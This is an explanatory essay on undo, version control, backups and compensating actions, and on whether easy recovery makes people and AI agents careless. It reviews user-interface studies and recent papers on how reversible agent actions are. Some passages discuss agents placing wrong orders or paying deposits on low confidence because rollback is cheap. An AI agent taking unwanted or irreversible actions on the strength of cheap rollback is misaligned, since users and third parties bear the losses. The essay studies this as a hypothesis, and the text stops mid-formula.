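# Does the ability to undo make people and AI agents careless?

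## What undo is, and what risk compensation means

Undo is any means of returning a system to an earlier state after an action. Examples include the keystroke that restores a deleted sentence, the saved version of a program that a developer returns to after a bad change, and the backup a company uses to rebuild a lost database. When mistakes are easier to fix, people may try more things, take less care, or both. The same may be true of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to edit files and run commands on a person's behalf.

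Suppose a writer wants to see how a document reads without one of its pages. She deletes the page without rereading it, because she expects one keystroke to bring it back. Then she switches to the outline view to look at the headings, decides she needs the page after all, and opens the Edit menu, where the Undo command is greyed out. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) describes this behaviour in Microsoft Word 5.1, where undo still worked after a switch between the normal and page-layout views but not after a switch to or from the outline view. Microsoft fixed this in Word 6. If Word had had no undo, she might have copied the page somewhere safe before deleting it.

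Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, in *Reflections on Undo*, distinguish undo as a user's intention to recover a past situation from undo as a function that a program offers. A person can often recover without the function, by deleting a mistyped letter or dragging a picture back to where it was. She needs it when a small action has a large effect, such as a stray keypress that replaces a whole selected document. Every undo function can reverse only some changes, and the set it can reverse is its recovery boundary. Word's undo could reverse the writer's deletion until she changed the view, which put the deletion outside that boundary.

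### How each kind of undo works, and where it stops

An editor records each change in a command history, and undo reverses the latest change still in force. In an example from Mancini and colleagues, a user types "hi", types "everybody", and then presses undo. The full history now holds all three actions, but the list of commands in force holds only the first, so the screen shows "hi". The typing of "everybody" moves to a separate list, from which redo can restore it. In most editors, any new edit at this point empties the redo list.

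Text editors differ in what they count as one change. Word 5.1 treated a short run of typing as a single change. Earlier versions recorded every character separately, so a user who accidentally typed several letters over a selected passage could undo only the last letter and lost the passage. Few users know such rules. In *Errors and User Control* (2011), an MIT OpenCourseWare class exercise, students experiment to find out how many undo histories a web page's text boxes keep, how much each undo reverses, and whether it also restores the cursor position.

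Undo is also hard to predict for a logical reason. Mancini and colleagues show that no realistic program can have an undo that always reverses whatever came just before, including another undo. If one command leads from state S to state A, and another leads from S to state B, undo leads back to S in both cases. A second undo has to reverse the first, so it must lead from S to A in one case and to B in the other. Since it starts from the same state both times, A and B must be the same, and the program can have no more than two states. Real programs avoid this problem by keeping a history separate from the document. The user sees only the document, so two documents that look identical can behave differently when the user presses undo. Dix and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Wright, Monk and Harrison in which users of Word 5.1 could not predict what undo would do in all circumstances. *Dealing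 with Undo* treats this gap in the user's knowledge as a source of risk in its own right.

In current versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, users can undo their last 100 undoable actions by default, according to Microsoft's *Undo, redo, or repeat an action*. Running a macro in Excel clears the whole list. Saving a file cannot be undone, but a user who has saved a bad edit can still undo the edit and save again. Once she closes the file, the undo history is gone, and she has to rely on an older version in online storage, if there is one.

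Version control extends the boundary across months and years. Git, the system that most programmers use, stores a snapshot of the project each time the user makes a commit, as GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) explains, and the user can go back to an earlier one. But the user has to remember to commit. According to *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's manual, users can almost always recover what they have committed, even from a deleted branch, while work that they never committed is "likely never to be seen again". One of Git's own undo commands can destroy uncommitted work, because it returns a file to its last committed version and discards everything written in it since.

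More than one kind of undo may cover the same deleted file. The course page *Undoing mistakes with Git* gives the order in which to try them. The user starts with the editor's undo. If that fails and she has ever staged the file (marked it for a coming commit), Git can restore it. If she never staged it, she looks in the operating system's trash can, and if the file isn't there, it is gone.

The trash can is an example of delayed deletion, in which the system hides an item at once and destroys it later. Git similarly keeps lost commits for a while, as Packt's *Data recovery and troubleshooting* describes, until a clean-up called garbage collection removes those that nothing refers to any more. Whether a deletion can still be undone depends partly on how much time has passed and partly on how the item was deleted, since deleting a file from the command line usually bypasses the trash.

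Coding agents have added checkpoints, which are saved states of files or of an agent's session that a user can return to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates one at every user prompt, and the user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. It keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. A rewind undoes edits the agent made with its editing tool, but not changes it made to the same files by running shell commands. It also leaves in place edits by most subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands part of a job, and as a rule any changes the user makes by hand outside Claude Code. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control for permanent history. Users who don't know these limits may discover them only when a restore brings back less than they expected.

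A snapshot of a disk or database covers everything stored there, whichever program wrote it. A typical snapshot system saves only the data that changes afterwards, which is quick and uses little storage, but the snapshot stays on the same equipment as the original. A backup is a separate copy, preferably on other equipment in another place. Both include only what existed when they were made, so a company that restores last night's backup at noon loses the morning's work along with the mistake. A backup that shares a building or an administrator's password with the original can be lost in the same accident.

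Some actions have effects that no backup can reverse, such as sending an email that somebody has since read. A compensating action is a new action that makes up for one of these, as a refund does for a payment. The idea comes from database research. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting long transactions, which tied up database resources and delayed shorter ones, into sequences of smaller transactions. If one of these fails, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) extends the method to transactions that went through correctly but that somebody later recognises as mistakes for reasons outside the system. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends the method for cloud applications, which often spread one business operation over several data stores. A compensating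 action is undo only in a loose sense, because it does not restore the earlier state. For example, a customer who gets a refund after a week has still been without her money for that week.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort AI agents' actions by how fully they can be undone. They call reading a file idempotent, because it changes nothing in the world and needs no undo. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Sending an email or booking a ticket is compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction and the ticket can be cancelled for a fee. Settling a payment, or deleting unique data that has no backup, is irreversible. They also distinguish the outside world from the agent's context, which is the accumulated text it works from. The context can always be cut back to an earlier point, but the world can be restored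 only in part, so an agent can lose its record of an action whose effects persist.

Zhai and colleagues prove that when a user changes her request midway, a conflict with a compensable action always causes some loss, and a conflict with an irreversible one rules out full success. The proof follows directly from their definitions, so the useful part is the classification of actions. The classes are less fixed than the examples suggest, because whether an action can be reversed or compensated depends on its circumstances as well as on the action itself. Deleting a file stops being irreversible once a backup exists, and a payment becomes compensable if the payee agrees to refund it. For a similar reason, their "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that are either harmless or exactly reversible, is a rough guide to any one run. If an agent reads fifty files and makes one payment,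 the payment is the action that matters.

### Risk compensation, risk homeostasis and moral hazard

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has reduced the expected harm from doing so. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The offset is the share of the measure's protective effect that the riskier behaviour cancels.

Suppose a programmer makes 10 destructive mistakes a month and loses an hour to each. She then gets an undo feature that reverses nine mistakes in ten. If she works as before, she loses one hour a month instead of ten, saving nine. If she grows bolder and makes 20 such mistakes, the undo feature fails to reverse two of them, so she loses two hours and saves eight. Her boldness has offset one of the nine hours saved, or about 11 per cent. She is still much better off than before, and this calculation leaves out whatever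 she gained from the extra attempts.

Risk homeostasis is a stronger theory than risk compensation. It holds that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a personal target level. Gerald Wilde, of Queen's University in Canada, proposed it in 1982. He argued that people set this level by weighing the expected benefits and costs of risky behaviour against those of safe behaviour. Under this theory, the programmer would keep growing bolder until she made 100 mistakes a month, ten of them escaped the undo, and she lost her ten hours again, an offset of 100 per cent. If undo reversed 99 mistakes in 100, a full offset would take a hundredfold increase in mistakes, provided that the ones that escaped were no worse than the rest. Risk compensation does not imply any particular offset. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that the offset to American car safety rules was almost complete,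 but later researchers have disputed both his result and Wilde's theory.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A contractor changes a client's live database without a test, knowing that the client's staff will spend the night restoring it if the change goes wrong. He may do this even if the potential loss is as large as ever, because it falls on others. The writer who lost her page, by contrast, took a risk that seemed small because of undo, and she bore the whole loss herself. A backup can cause both risk compensation and moral hazard when it reduces the damage and leaves the repair to another department.

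These three ideas concern the consequences of an error, whereas over-trust in a machine's judgement is a belief that the machine seldom errs. One manager may approve an agent's code unread because she thinks the agent is nearly always right. Another may judge the agent's reliability accurately and still approve its code unread because he can roll it back tomorrow. If the company removes the rollback, only the second manager has a reason to start reading. A mistaken belief about the undo also concerns the consequences of an error. Someone who wrongly thinks that a checkpoint covers shell commands may judge the agent's reliability correctly and still underestimate the damage a mistake will do.

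### Three views of undo

One view is that undo helps people learn by trying, because they explore more when a wrong turn does little harm. A less hopeful view draws on an argument from Dix and colleagues. Users come to rely on an undo that nearly always works, and then make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, which undo cannot always reverse. A third view is that boldness does little harm in itself, but is harmful when people misjudge what can be recovered or when someone else bears the consequences of the risks they take.

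The views differ on questions of fact. They disagree about whether, and by how much, behaviour changes when people or agents can undo, whether the undo works when somebody needs it, and who bears the harm when it does not.

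## The view that undo helps people learn by trying

Someone who doesn't know what a command does can read about it, ask a colleague, or run it and see. Running it is often quickest, if a wrong guess does no lasting harm. People who believe undo helps learning think that users who can't reverse their mistakes become afraid to guess, and so learn slowly. Michael Good argued this in *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, a paper about a text editor called Etude. He compared a beginner using an unfamiliar system to someone walking a tightrope in a blindfold. The beginner can't predict what her commands will do, fears making an error she can't repair, and becomes "overly timid and cautious". To relieve this fear, Etude had an undo key that could reverse a single operation or a whole sequence of them.

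In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman asked why some programs delighted their users while others were accepted only grudgingly. He found that users of the delightful programs acted directly on something they could see, such as a page of text or a map, instead of typing commands about it. Their actions were also quick, came in small steps and were easy to reverse. In one system, a user moved through a picture of a company's offices with a joystick. If she entered the wrong room, she backed out and tried another, and Shneiderman remarks that "no stigma is attached to the error". In a video game, a player who steers a spaceship too far left steers it right again and needs no error message. Enthusiastic users reported confidence, enjoyment and a wish to explore the more powerful parts of the system.

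### How a cheap way back could speed up learning

*Supercharging Trial-and-Error for Learning Complex Software Applications* (Masson, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2022) divides trial and error into four steps. The user looks for a likely command, runs it, judges whether the result is what she wanted and, if it isn't, returns to a clean state. Undo shortens the last step. Suppose a learner needs 10 seconds to run a command and judge the result, and 50 seconds to repair the document by hand after a wrong one. In ten minutes she can try 10 wrong commands, or 54 if undo cuts the repair to one second.

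Undo may also change which commands a beginner is willing to try. In a picture editor, she might leave a command called "Flatten" alone because she doesn't know what it would do to her picture. With undo she can run it, look at the result, go back, and run it again to compare. Trying even the wrong command can be useful, since she may remember it when a later task calls for it.

More trials teach a user more only if she can see what each one did. If a command changes a hidden setting, she may undo it without having learned anything. Shneiderman therefore pairs reversal with immediate display, which lets users see whether an action is moving them towards their goal and change direction if it isn't.

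Shneiderman's evidence for these claims was thin. He had talked mostly to people who already loved the programs, which differed from older ones in many ways. He cited a finding by Roberts that people finished their work in about half the time with editors that displayed a full page as with editors that worked on one line at a time. But the full-page editors also showed the text as it would print and responded faster, so the speedup cannot be attributed to undo. Shneiderman himself attributed users' lower anxiety to comprehensible systems as well as to reversible actions. Hutchins and colleagues quoted his list of benefits in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, asked "Can this really be true?", and answered that there must be problems too.

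There is better evidence that people like to learn by trying and often succeed. Masson and colleagues reviewed eight observational and diary studies of people learning software for drawing, email, marketing, 3D design and other work. Six of the eight reported that trial and error had a high success rate. In one of them, by Novick and colleagues, users who tried things out succeeded more often and finished sooner than those who turned to help, though only about half of trial-and-error episodes succeeded.

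The difficulties reported in the same review are harder to reconcile with the view that undo helps people learn by trying. Six studies reported that users could not find the command they needed, while only one reported that recovering from a wrong attempt took a lot of time or effort. Perhaps undo had already made recovery easy in most of these programs, in which case better menus would help learners more than further improvements to undo. Masson and colleagues still think that modern programs make it too hard to test several commands without accidentally losing data. In Fusion 360, a 3D design program, they built a sandbox that lets users try a command on a copy of their work or on an example, then discard the result or apply it to the real document. They present it as a proof of concept, so it illustrates their argument but is not a test of how much people learn from it.

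### Blocking errors instead of reversing them

A designer can also protect beginners from an error by making it impossible. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers took a commercial word processor and disabled the functions that new users seldom need but that often confuse them. In an earlier experiment with such an interface, beginners on the full program had spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the training interface blocked. Those who used the training interface learned substantially faster and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. In two further experiments by Carroll and Carrithers, the training interface made learning more efficient both for people who learned by doing and for people who learned from the book.

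These results support one premise of the hopeful view, that beginners lose a lot of time to errors. If undo had made every recovery instant, beginners on the full program would have saved roughly a quarter of their time at most, unless it also made them more willing to try things.

The training wheels prevented some mistakes, so the results do not show that freedom to make mistakes helps people learn. Carroll and Kay's *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine* tested a training simulator that restricted beginners even further, allowing only one path through the word processor's functions. Beginners who used it got started better than those who trained on the real program, and the version that combined prompts with automatic error correction was particularly efficient. At least in the first hours, beginners may gain more from having fewer choices than from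 being able to reverse a wrong one.

In error management training, trainers encourage learners to make errors and learn from them. The method needs errors that do little harm, and undo is one way to limit the harm. But encouraging errors also changes what learners think an error means, so a benefit from the training would not by itself show that undo helps.

### Experiments that compare undo with no undo

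A more direct test compares what people do with and without undo. *Action-Based Undo* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes such a test with 24 people in virtual reality headsets, using virtual objects that fall and collide as real ones do. Each person set up five dominoes between two that were already standing, pushed the first so that the whole row fell, and then stood all seven upright again. They did this with a short straight row, a longer straight row and a curve.

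The experiment had three conditions. In the first, participants had no undo and picked up every domino by hand. In the second, each undo reversed the latest movement of a single object, so restoring a fallen row took several undos. In the third, one undo reversed the push and everything that followed from it, so the whole row stood up at once. Participants recovered fastest and with the fewest interactions in the third condition, and they rated both kinds of undo favourably.

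The result is unsurprising, since the task was mostly to recover from a fall that the experimenters had ordered. Participants did not have to decide whether to risk knocking something over, so the experiment measures how fast people recover, not whether undo makes them try more.

The preprint also describes an experiment by Rasch and colleagues that compared three kinds of undo with no undo in a shared virtual space. The first kind reversed only the user's own actions, the second reversed changes to objects the user selected, and the third reversed everything anyone had done. Undo helped people recover from errors and reduced their frustration and the effort the task required. The lower frustration is relevant to Good's claim about anxious beginners, although that claim concerns the fear people feel before they make a mistake.

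Researchers cannot measure exploration just by counting how often people press undo, because people also press it when they are stuck, and a program's records alone don't separate the two. Akers, Simpson and colleagues (2009), in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, had 35 people work in SketchUp, a 3D modelling program, and examined the moments when participants undid or erased something. Those moments revealed over 90 per cent of the usability problems that the researchers rated as severe.

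### Where the claim about exploration comes from

Designers often say that users with undo explore more. *Undo for anyone, anywhere, anytime* promises that users of Joyce, a system that records their actions across several programs, can experiment with their history without irreversible effects, but this is what the designers hoped for. Myers, Lai and colleagues go further in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015), writing that studies have shown users with undo to be "more comfortable exploring and trying new commands". They cite one source for this, a four-page paper from 2011.

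That paper is *History Repeats Itself More Easily When You Log It*, in which Kuttal, Sarma and Rothermel tested saved versions in Yahoo! Pipes. This was a website where people without much programming knowledge could combine data from other sites by wiring ready-made modules into a "pipe". The researchers added a tool that saved a new version whenever a user saved or copied a pipe, and that let the user go back to any version. They tested it with 24 students, half of whom studied computer science and half of whom had no programming training. Each student built two new pipes, each from parts of an existing one, and repaired two pipes that had two faults each. They had saved versions for one task of each kind and not for the other. The researchers measured how correct the pipes were and how long the work took, neither of which shows how much the students explored.

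*On the Benefits of Providing Versioning Support for End Users* (2014), by the same researchers, analyses the experiment at greater length. With saved versions, the average correctness score rose from 65 to 88 per cent for building and from 53 to 74 per cent for repairs. Average time fell from about 18 to 14 minutes for building and from about 21 to 16 minutes for repairs. The earlier paper found no statistically significant time saving in either task, but the longer analysis, which combined the two tasks, found one.

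In the later article, Kuttal and colleagues describe people with saved versions as "more adventurous" and say that they explored more ideas because they knew they could return. One participant tried four ideas and remarked that he could always go back. But when the researchers counted how often people explored an alternative idea while building a pipe, they found 80 instances without saved versions and 38 with them. Backtracking, in which a user abandons a line of work and reverses her changes, also fell by about half, from 74 instances to 36.

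Their explanation is that people without saved versions kept no record of what they had tried, and so repeated some failed ideas. This is plausible. If it is right, the count of 80 includes many repeats, and the people with versions could have tried more different ideas in fewer attempts. But the totals do not establish this, and taken at face value they suggest the opposite. The claim about exploration therefore rests on the researchers' observations of participants' behavior and on what participants told them.

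The experiment also does not isolate the effect of being able to go back. Participants pressed the undo button only nine times but consulted the list of past versions 206 times. The researchers had filled that list beforehand with six or seven versions of each pipe, marked to show which had run successfully. Participants could use it to look for where a working pipe had stopped working. One computer science student did this and repaired his pipe in about nine minutes, after spending 40 minutes on the other repair task without success. Participants who did not know how to connect two modules could open an older version to see how.

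So the list also served as a set of worked examples and a record of tests, which would have helped even a person who never reversed anything. To find out whether undo itself encourages exploration, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same record, let only some of them return to earlier versions, and count the different commands each person tried. The experiment by Kuttal and colleagues is good evidence that saved versions improve people's work, but weak evidence that they do so by making people bolder.

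### Whether easy trying replaces thinking

Even if undo leads people to try more, they may think less. A user who can easily reverse any command has little reason to work out beforehand what it will do, and she may reach a result without understanding how. Three of the eight studies in the review by Masson and colleagues found that trial and error left people with poor solutions. Some users stay at a mediocre level of skill because the method they stumbled on is good enough. They also overestimate how well trial and error serves them, forget their failures easily, and keep at it even when the help pages would be quicker. These problems aren't specific to undo, but undo removes one of the drawbacks of trial and error that might have sent users to the help pages.

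How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a user has to pick the right command out of eight, each attempt takes five seconds, and she could work out the answer in a minute. Trying them in random order takes four and a half attempts on average, or about 23 seconds, so with instant undo it makes sense to guess. If each wrong command takes a minute to repair, guessing takes nearly four minutes, and working out the answer first is much faster.

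If the task has three such steps and only the final result shows whether she got them right, there are 512 combinations to try. At 15 seconds each, a blind search takes over an hour on average, even if undoing takes no time. She could have worked out the answer in three minutes of thought. But if the program showed her after every step whether it was right, she could find all three by trial in a little over a minute. Easy undo can replace thought when each action quickly shows whether it was a good one. It helps much less when the outcome depends on several choices together, as in designing a database or planning a long document.

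Saved versions also have an advantage over a plain undo key here. A new edit usually empties the redo list, so a user who has undone one idea and started on another may later repeat the first. The participants who could consult a list of past attempts had less to remember, which may be why they repeated themselves less. Their work was also more correct, so that experiment gives no sign that saved versions made them think worse, although the examples in the list may have hidden such an effect.

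People plan more for recovery when undo is limited. Before building their tool, Myers and colleagues interviewed nine regular users of Photoshop, a picture editor. Its history panel kept only the last 20 steps by default and lost them when the user closed the file. These users often duplicated a layer of the picture or saved a copy of the whole file before they experimented. One said that anyone who relied on the history panel was "asking to get burned". The interviewers then asked them to play an artist whose indecisive boss kept ordering changes and later wanted some of them reversed. Participants put a change on a separate layer when they expected to reverse it, but usually had to start over when they hadn't expected to.

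The users' planning took time and attention, and it still failed whenever they guessed wrong about what they would want to reverse. They were planning how to get back to an earlier version rather than thinking about how the picture should look. If a better undo had made this planning unnecessary, they could have put that effort into the picture or simply done less work. We can't tell from the interviews which they would have done.

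As expected, the students using Yahoo! Pipes took fewer precautions when they had saved versions. Without them, ten of twelve participants copied the original pipe before changing anything, and the other two started from scratch with the original open in another window. With saved versions, three quarters worked directly on the original, and the researchers believe this was because the students knew they could revert. This is a small and sensible case of risk compensation, because saved versions made the earlier precautions unnecessary.

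Dix and colleagues worry about what happens when users drop such precautions and undo then doesn't work, and there were two examples of this in the same experiment. The tool made a version only when the user saved her pipe, and two participants who had saved versions available still lost their work and had to start again. Another participant did his first tasks with saved versions and later ones without them. He made a series of changes thinking the tool was still saving them, and found out that it wasn't when he wanted to go back to an earlier one.

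## The view that undo invites mistakes it cannot always reverse

Dix and colleagues accept that undo protects users when a small slip does a lot of damage, but they argue that it also brings back some of the danger. Users who can reverse almost anything get used to trying things and retracing their steps, so they do more things that need reversing. Because undo can't reverse everything, now and then one of the extra mistakes is permanent. Without undo, the user would have been more careful and would not have made it.

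### Two accidents in Word

In the first accident, Word 5.1 greyed out the Undo command after the user switched to outline view. Word 5.1 distinguished active commands, which change the document, from passive ones such as scrolling, and undo skipped the passive commands to reverse the latest active one. Changing the view does not alter the text, so users could reasonably expect undo to skip that too, and for some changes of view it did. Print preview also blocked undo, but users couldn't edit text there, so the loss would probably have surprised them less. Outline view was an editing view like the others, and someone who had already used undo after several changes of view had good reason to expect it to work after this one.

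In Dix and colleagues' version, the user deletes the text by accident and changes the view before she notices. She would have lost the same text in a program with no undo. The example therefore shows that undo can fail to reverse a mistake, but not that undo caused the loss. It illustrates the whole argument only if she was less careful because she relied on undo, like the writer who deleted a page without rereading it.

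Their other accident happens in Word 6, which let users undo up to 100 steps. A user discovers an earlier mistake and opens the menu of past commands. She isn't sure how far back to go, the list scrolls quickly, and when she releases the mouse button she has undone everything and the screen is blank. She can still redo it all, but as she reaches for the redo button, her hand touches the space bar. Word treats the space as a new edit and empties the redo list. Undo now only removes the space, so her work is lost unless she has saved the document.

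Undo can cause the kind of damage it is meant to repair, even when nobody is reckless, because a single movement can wipe out a hundred commands. Dix and colleagues conclude that the more steps a program can undo, the greater the risk. That is true of the largest possible loss, but the average loss may still fall, since a longer history also lets people recover from mistakes they notice late. Designers can remove this danger. Dix and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation after a big undo, and they mention systems that keep both the old and the new line of work, although these are harder to build and display.

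Dix and colleagues concede that an undo that works 99 per cent of the time may be no worse overall than having none. A year later, in *Dealing with Undo*, they said it may be better. They did not measure the 99 per cent; it illustrates an undo that nearly always works. They conclude that some errors will happen with undo that would not have happened without it, and a single such error would make that true. By the programmer's arithmetic, undo would do harm overall only if mistakes increased about a hundredfold or the ones it could not reverse were much worse than the rest.

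### Whether people with undo plan less

Some experimental evidence supports the premise that undo changes behaviour. In the preprint *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, researchers asked people to connect cities on a map with a limited length of road, with or without the option to undo. People who could undo planned less thoroughly at first. They then improved their routes by reversing decisions, mostly errors, and did better in the end than people who couldn't undo.

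*Undoing in human planning*, a conference paper about a very similar task, also found that undoing helped. People differed greatly in how often they undid their actions, and they tended to pause for a long time before a run of undos. The pauses suggest that people still stopped to think, but did some of their thinking after they had acted.

In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) tested how people plan when undo is less convenient. Their first experiment used a puzzle solved by sliding and jumping pieces, and made only the undo command less convenient. As a result, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Two further experiments, one with a sliding-tile puzzle and one with a task resembling office administration, locked people out for a time after their actions. Longer delays had the same effect, but they applied to more than undo, so only the first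 experiment isolates its role.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Easy undo improved the finished network in the map task, but it increased the number of moves people took to solve the puzzle. Someone who plans less may make more moves and still end up with a better result, provided that no move does lasting harm. No move did in the map task, because people could take back any road. In a task where some moves are permanent, each extra move is another chance to make a permanent mistake.

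Research on writing provides weaker evidence. According to a review of Haas's *Writing Technology*, writers planned significantly less with a word processor than with pen and paper, and started producing text much sooner. *Writing profiles* (Van Waes and Schellens, 2003) compared 60 word-processor sessions with 20 on paper, all by experienced writers, and found that the word-processor users spent more time on their first draft. A word processor differs from paper in many ways besides undo, so neither result shows what undo contributed.

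The argument also requires that bolder users make more mistakes. Dix and colleagues move quickly from exploring to taking risks to making errors, but these are different things. A user who tries a heading in bold, dislikes it and changes it back has not made a mistake in the relevant sense. In the Yahoo! Pipes experiment, students with saved versions took fewer precautions yet backtracked less, which also gives some reason for doubt, though the examples in their list of versions may explain why they backtracked less.

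An experiment to refute the first two premises would have to give everyone the same program and information but let only some people undo. If those people planned as carefully as the others and did no more things that needed reversing, undo would not be causing the behaviour that Dix and colleagues describe. The map and puzzle experiments come closest to this test, and their results on planning favour the argument.

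### What undo leaves unreversed

It was easy to show that undo misses some mistakes in Word 5.1, and it is even easier for AI agents, which can publish, pay and change other people's files. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from a small company in Singapore, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how fully a user could recover from their effects. They judged that 333 needed no undo, and put 115 of the other 203 (57 per cent) in the least reversible class. This class includes tools that send content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete it later, because people may already have read it.

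These figures are draft judgments made with the help of AI, and they count tools without measuring how often agents use them. They may be too pessimistic, because the researchers started from the broadest effect each tool could have. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original. Nearly all the others put the tool in a less reversible class, which would make the original figures too optimistic. The exact share is therefore very uncertain, but the claim that some actions are permanent does not depend on it.

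The restore tests in the same preprint are more informative, because Waghmare and Sufi ran the recovery and checked the result. In one set, a program edited a text file, and in some cases someone else then changed the file too. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the other person's later work. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

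In a database test, undoing an agent's work by deleting the table it had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have found nothing wrong. With Git, the documented way to reverse a commit did not fully restore a merge that had been in progress. The tests were chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so they cannot show how often restores go wrong, but they show that a restore can destroy good work as well as fail to recover lost work, much as the long undo did in Word 6.

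A designer might be able to make every mistake reversible in a narrow task, such as one person editing one document in a program that keeps every version. This is much harder when other people can see or change the same things.

### Whether boldness spreads to what undo does not cover

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises were true. Suppose an office worker experiments freely with the layout of her reports, because undo reverses layout changes, but reads every email twice before she sends it. She makes more mistakes than she would without undo, and undo does not cover every mistake she could make. Yet she has no extra permanent losses, because all her extra mistakes are reversible. The argument works only if her boldness with layouts carries over to emails, or if she is mistaken about what undo covers.

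Dix and colleagues think that people simply become used to an undo that nearly always works. That is plausible, especially when the exceptions look like the ordinary cases, as the outline view did. *Dealing with Undo* gives another example of why the exceptions are hard to learn. A user who types a word, scrolls down and presses undo may not know whether the program will reverse the typing, the scrolling or both.

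Users may also expect a different undo from the one they get. Cass, Fernandes and Polidore compared the usual kind, which reverses actions strictly from the most recent backwards, with two kinds that let users choose an earlier action to undo. One of these took account of which later actions depended on the chosen one. When the researchers asked people to undo something without telling them how, people tended towards that version. Someone who expects undo to work this way may be surprised when an ordinary editor reverses her most recent work instead.

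On the other hand, the Photoshop users who copied their files before experimenting did so because they knew the program's undo history was short. People who know the limits of undo can evidently be bold within them and careful beyond them.

A small change to the map task would test whether boldness with reversible actions spreads to permanent ones. Everyone would build some roads that nobody could remove, but only half the participants could undo their other roads. If that half made more mistakes with the permanent roads than the rest did, the experiment would have found the losses that Dix and colleagues predict. If they made no more, the argument would fail for this task. None of the experiments described here included this test, so it remains an inference that bolder behaviour leads to extra permanent losses.

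### Cheap recovery and the developers of AI agents

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) makes a related argument about the developers who decide how cautious an agent should be. In its opening example, an agent trying to rent a flat for its user pays a holding deposit, and then the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the process, which protects the user's data but loses her the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman propose that whenever an agent receives permission to do something with a real-world cost, it should also receive instructions for a compensating action. Such an action could not bring back the forfeited deposit, but it could cancel a pending charge or release money held in reserve.

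They then warn that this recovery might lead developers to let agents act with less certainty about what the user wants. Before an agent acts, the system can estimate how likely the action is to be what the user wanted. Developers set a minimum score, below which the agent stops and asks. Frequent questions annoy users and teach them to approve without reading, so developers already have a reason to lower the minimum. If the system can easily reverse a wrong guess, they have less reason to keep the minimum high.

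Suppose an agent orders supplies for small firms. With a strict minimum, it asks for confirmation 300 times a day and places 5 wrong orders. With a looser one, it asks 50 times and places 40 wrong orders, nearly all of which it cancels automatically. Customers get fewer questions, and the developer has a more pleasant product. But suppliers handle dozens more cancellations a day, and a few firms receive goods they didn't want.

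Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard, because the developer gets the benefit while others bear the computing and infrastructure costs and the wider risks of constant rollbacks. In the argument about Word, by contrast, the person who becomes careless also loses the work. Here the agent does not have to respond to undo, since the developer chooses a lower minimum and the agent applies it. But the moral hazard exists only where others bear the costs and risks. A company that runs an agent on its own systems pays for its own rollbacks, and has good reason to notice if there are too many.

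A lower minimum may also be sensible for actions such as cancellable orders. Bhatia and Neuman recommend that the minimum depend on how reversible an action is, so that an agent needs more confidence to pay a deposit than to reserve money it can release. Permanent losses would increase if a developer used one minimum for everything or misjudged how reversible an action was. Bhatia and Neuman believe that easy reversal also changes how people and agents treat irreversible steps, but they have no evidence for this, and the argument about Word has the same gap.

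They call the moral hazard a hypothesis and say they have not measured it in working systems. They add that researchers still debate risk compensation even in safety engineering, from which they borrowed the idea. They propose keeping automatic recovery but counting each use of it against the agent that made it necessary.

Companies that run agents could test the hypothesis with records they may already keep. They would compare the minimum scores, the number of wrong actions and the cost of reversing them before and after a team added automatic recovery, counting reversible and irreversible actions separately. The hypothesis would be wrong for any team that left its minimums unchanged, or lowered them only where users saved more than the extra rollbacks cost them and everyone else.

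## The view that harm depends on false beliefs about undo and on who pays

Bhatia and Neuman's developer lets an agent guess more often because other people bear some of the consequences of wrong guesses. Some economists who study safety devices likewise say people decide how much care to take by weighing its burdens and benefits to themselves. Like Dix and colleagues, they expect people to grow bolder when mistakes do less damage. But they don't count boldness itself as harm, because it has benefits, such as saving time or letting people try more ideas. By this reasoning, undo does harm when its users misjudge what it can recover, or when other people bear the losses it can't reverse.

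Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, build on Blomquist's 1986 model of driving. In that model, under plausible conditions, drivers make less effort to be safe when something outside their control makes driving safer. Hoy and Polborn also ask whether people end up better or worse off as a result.

### How many extra mistakes undo can absorb

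Let p₀ be the number of mistakes a user makes in a month without undo, and p₁ the number she makes with it. L is the cost of a mistake she can't reverse, c is the cost of reversing one, and q is the actual recovery rate, the share of mistakes that undo really reverses. Without undo, her mistakes cost her p₀L a month. With undo, the expected cost of a mistake is

E = (1 − q)L + qc

and she loses p₁E a month. Undo therefore raises her total losses only if

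p₁/p₀ > 1 / ((1 − q) + q(c/L)).

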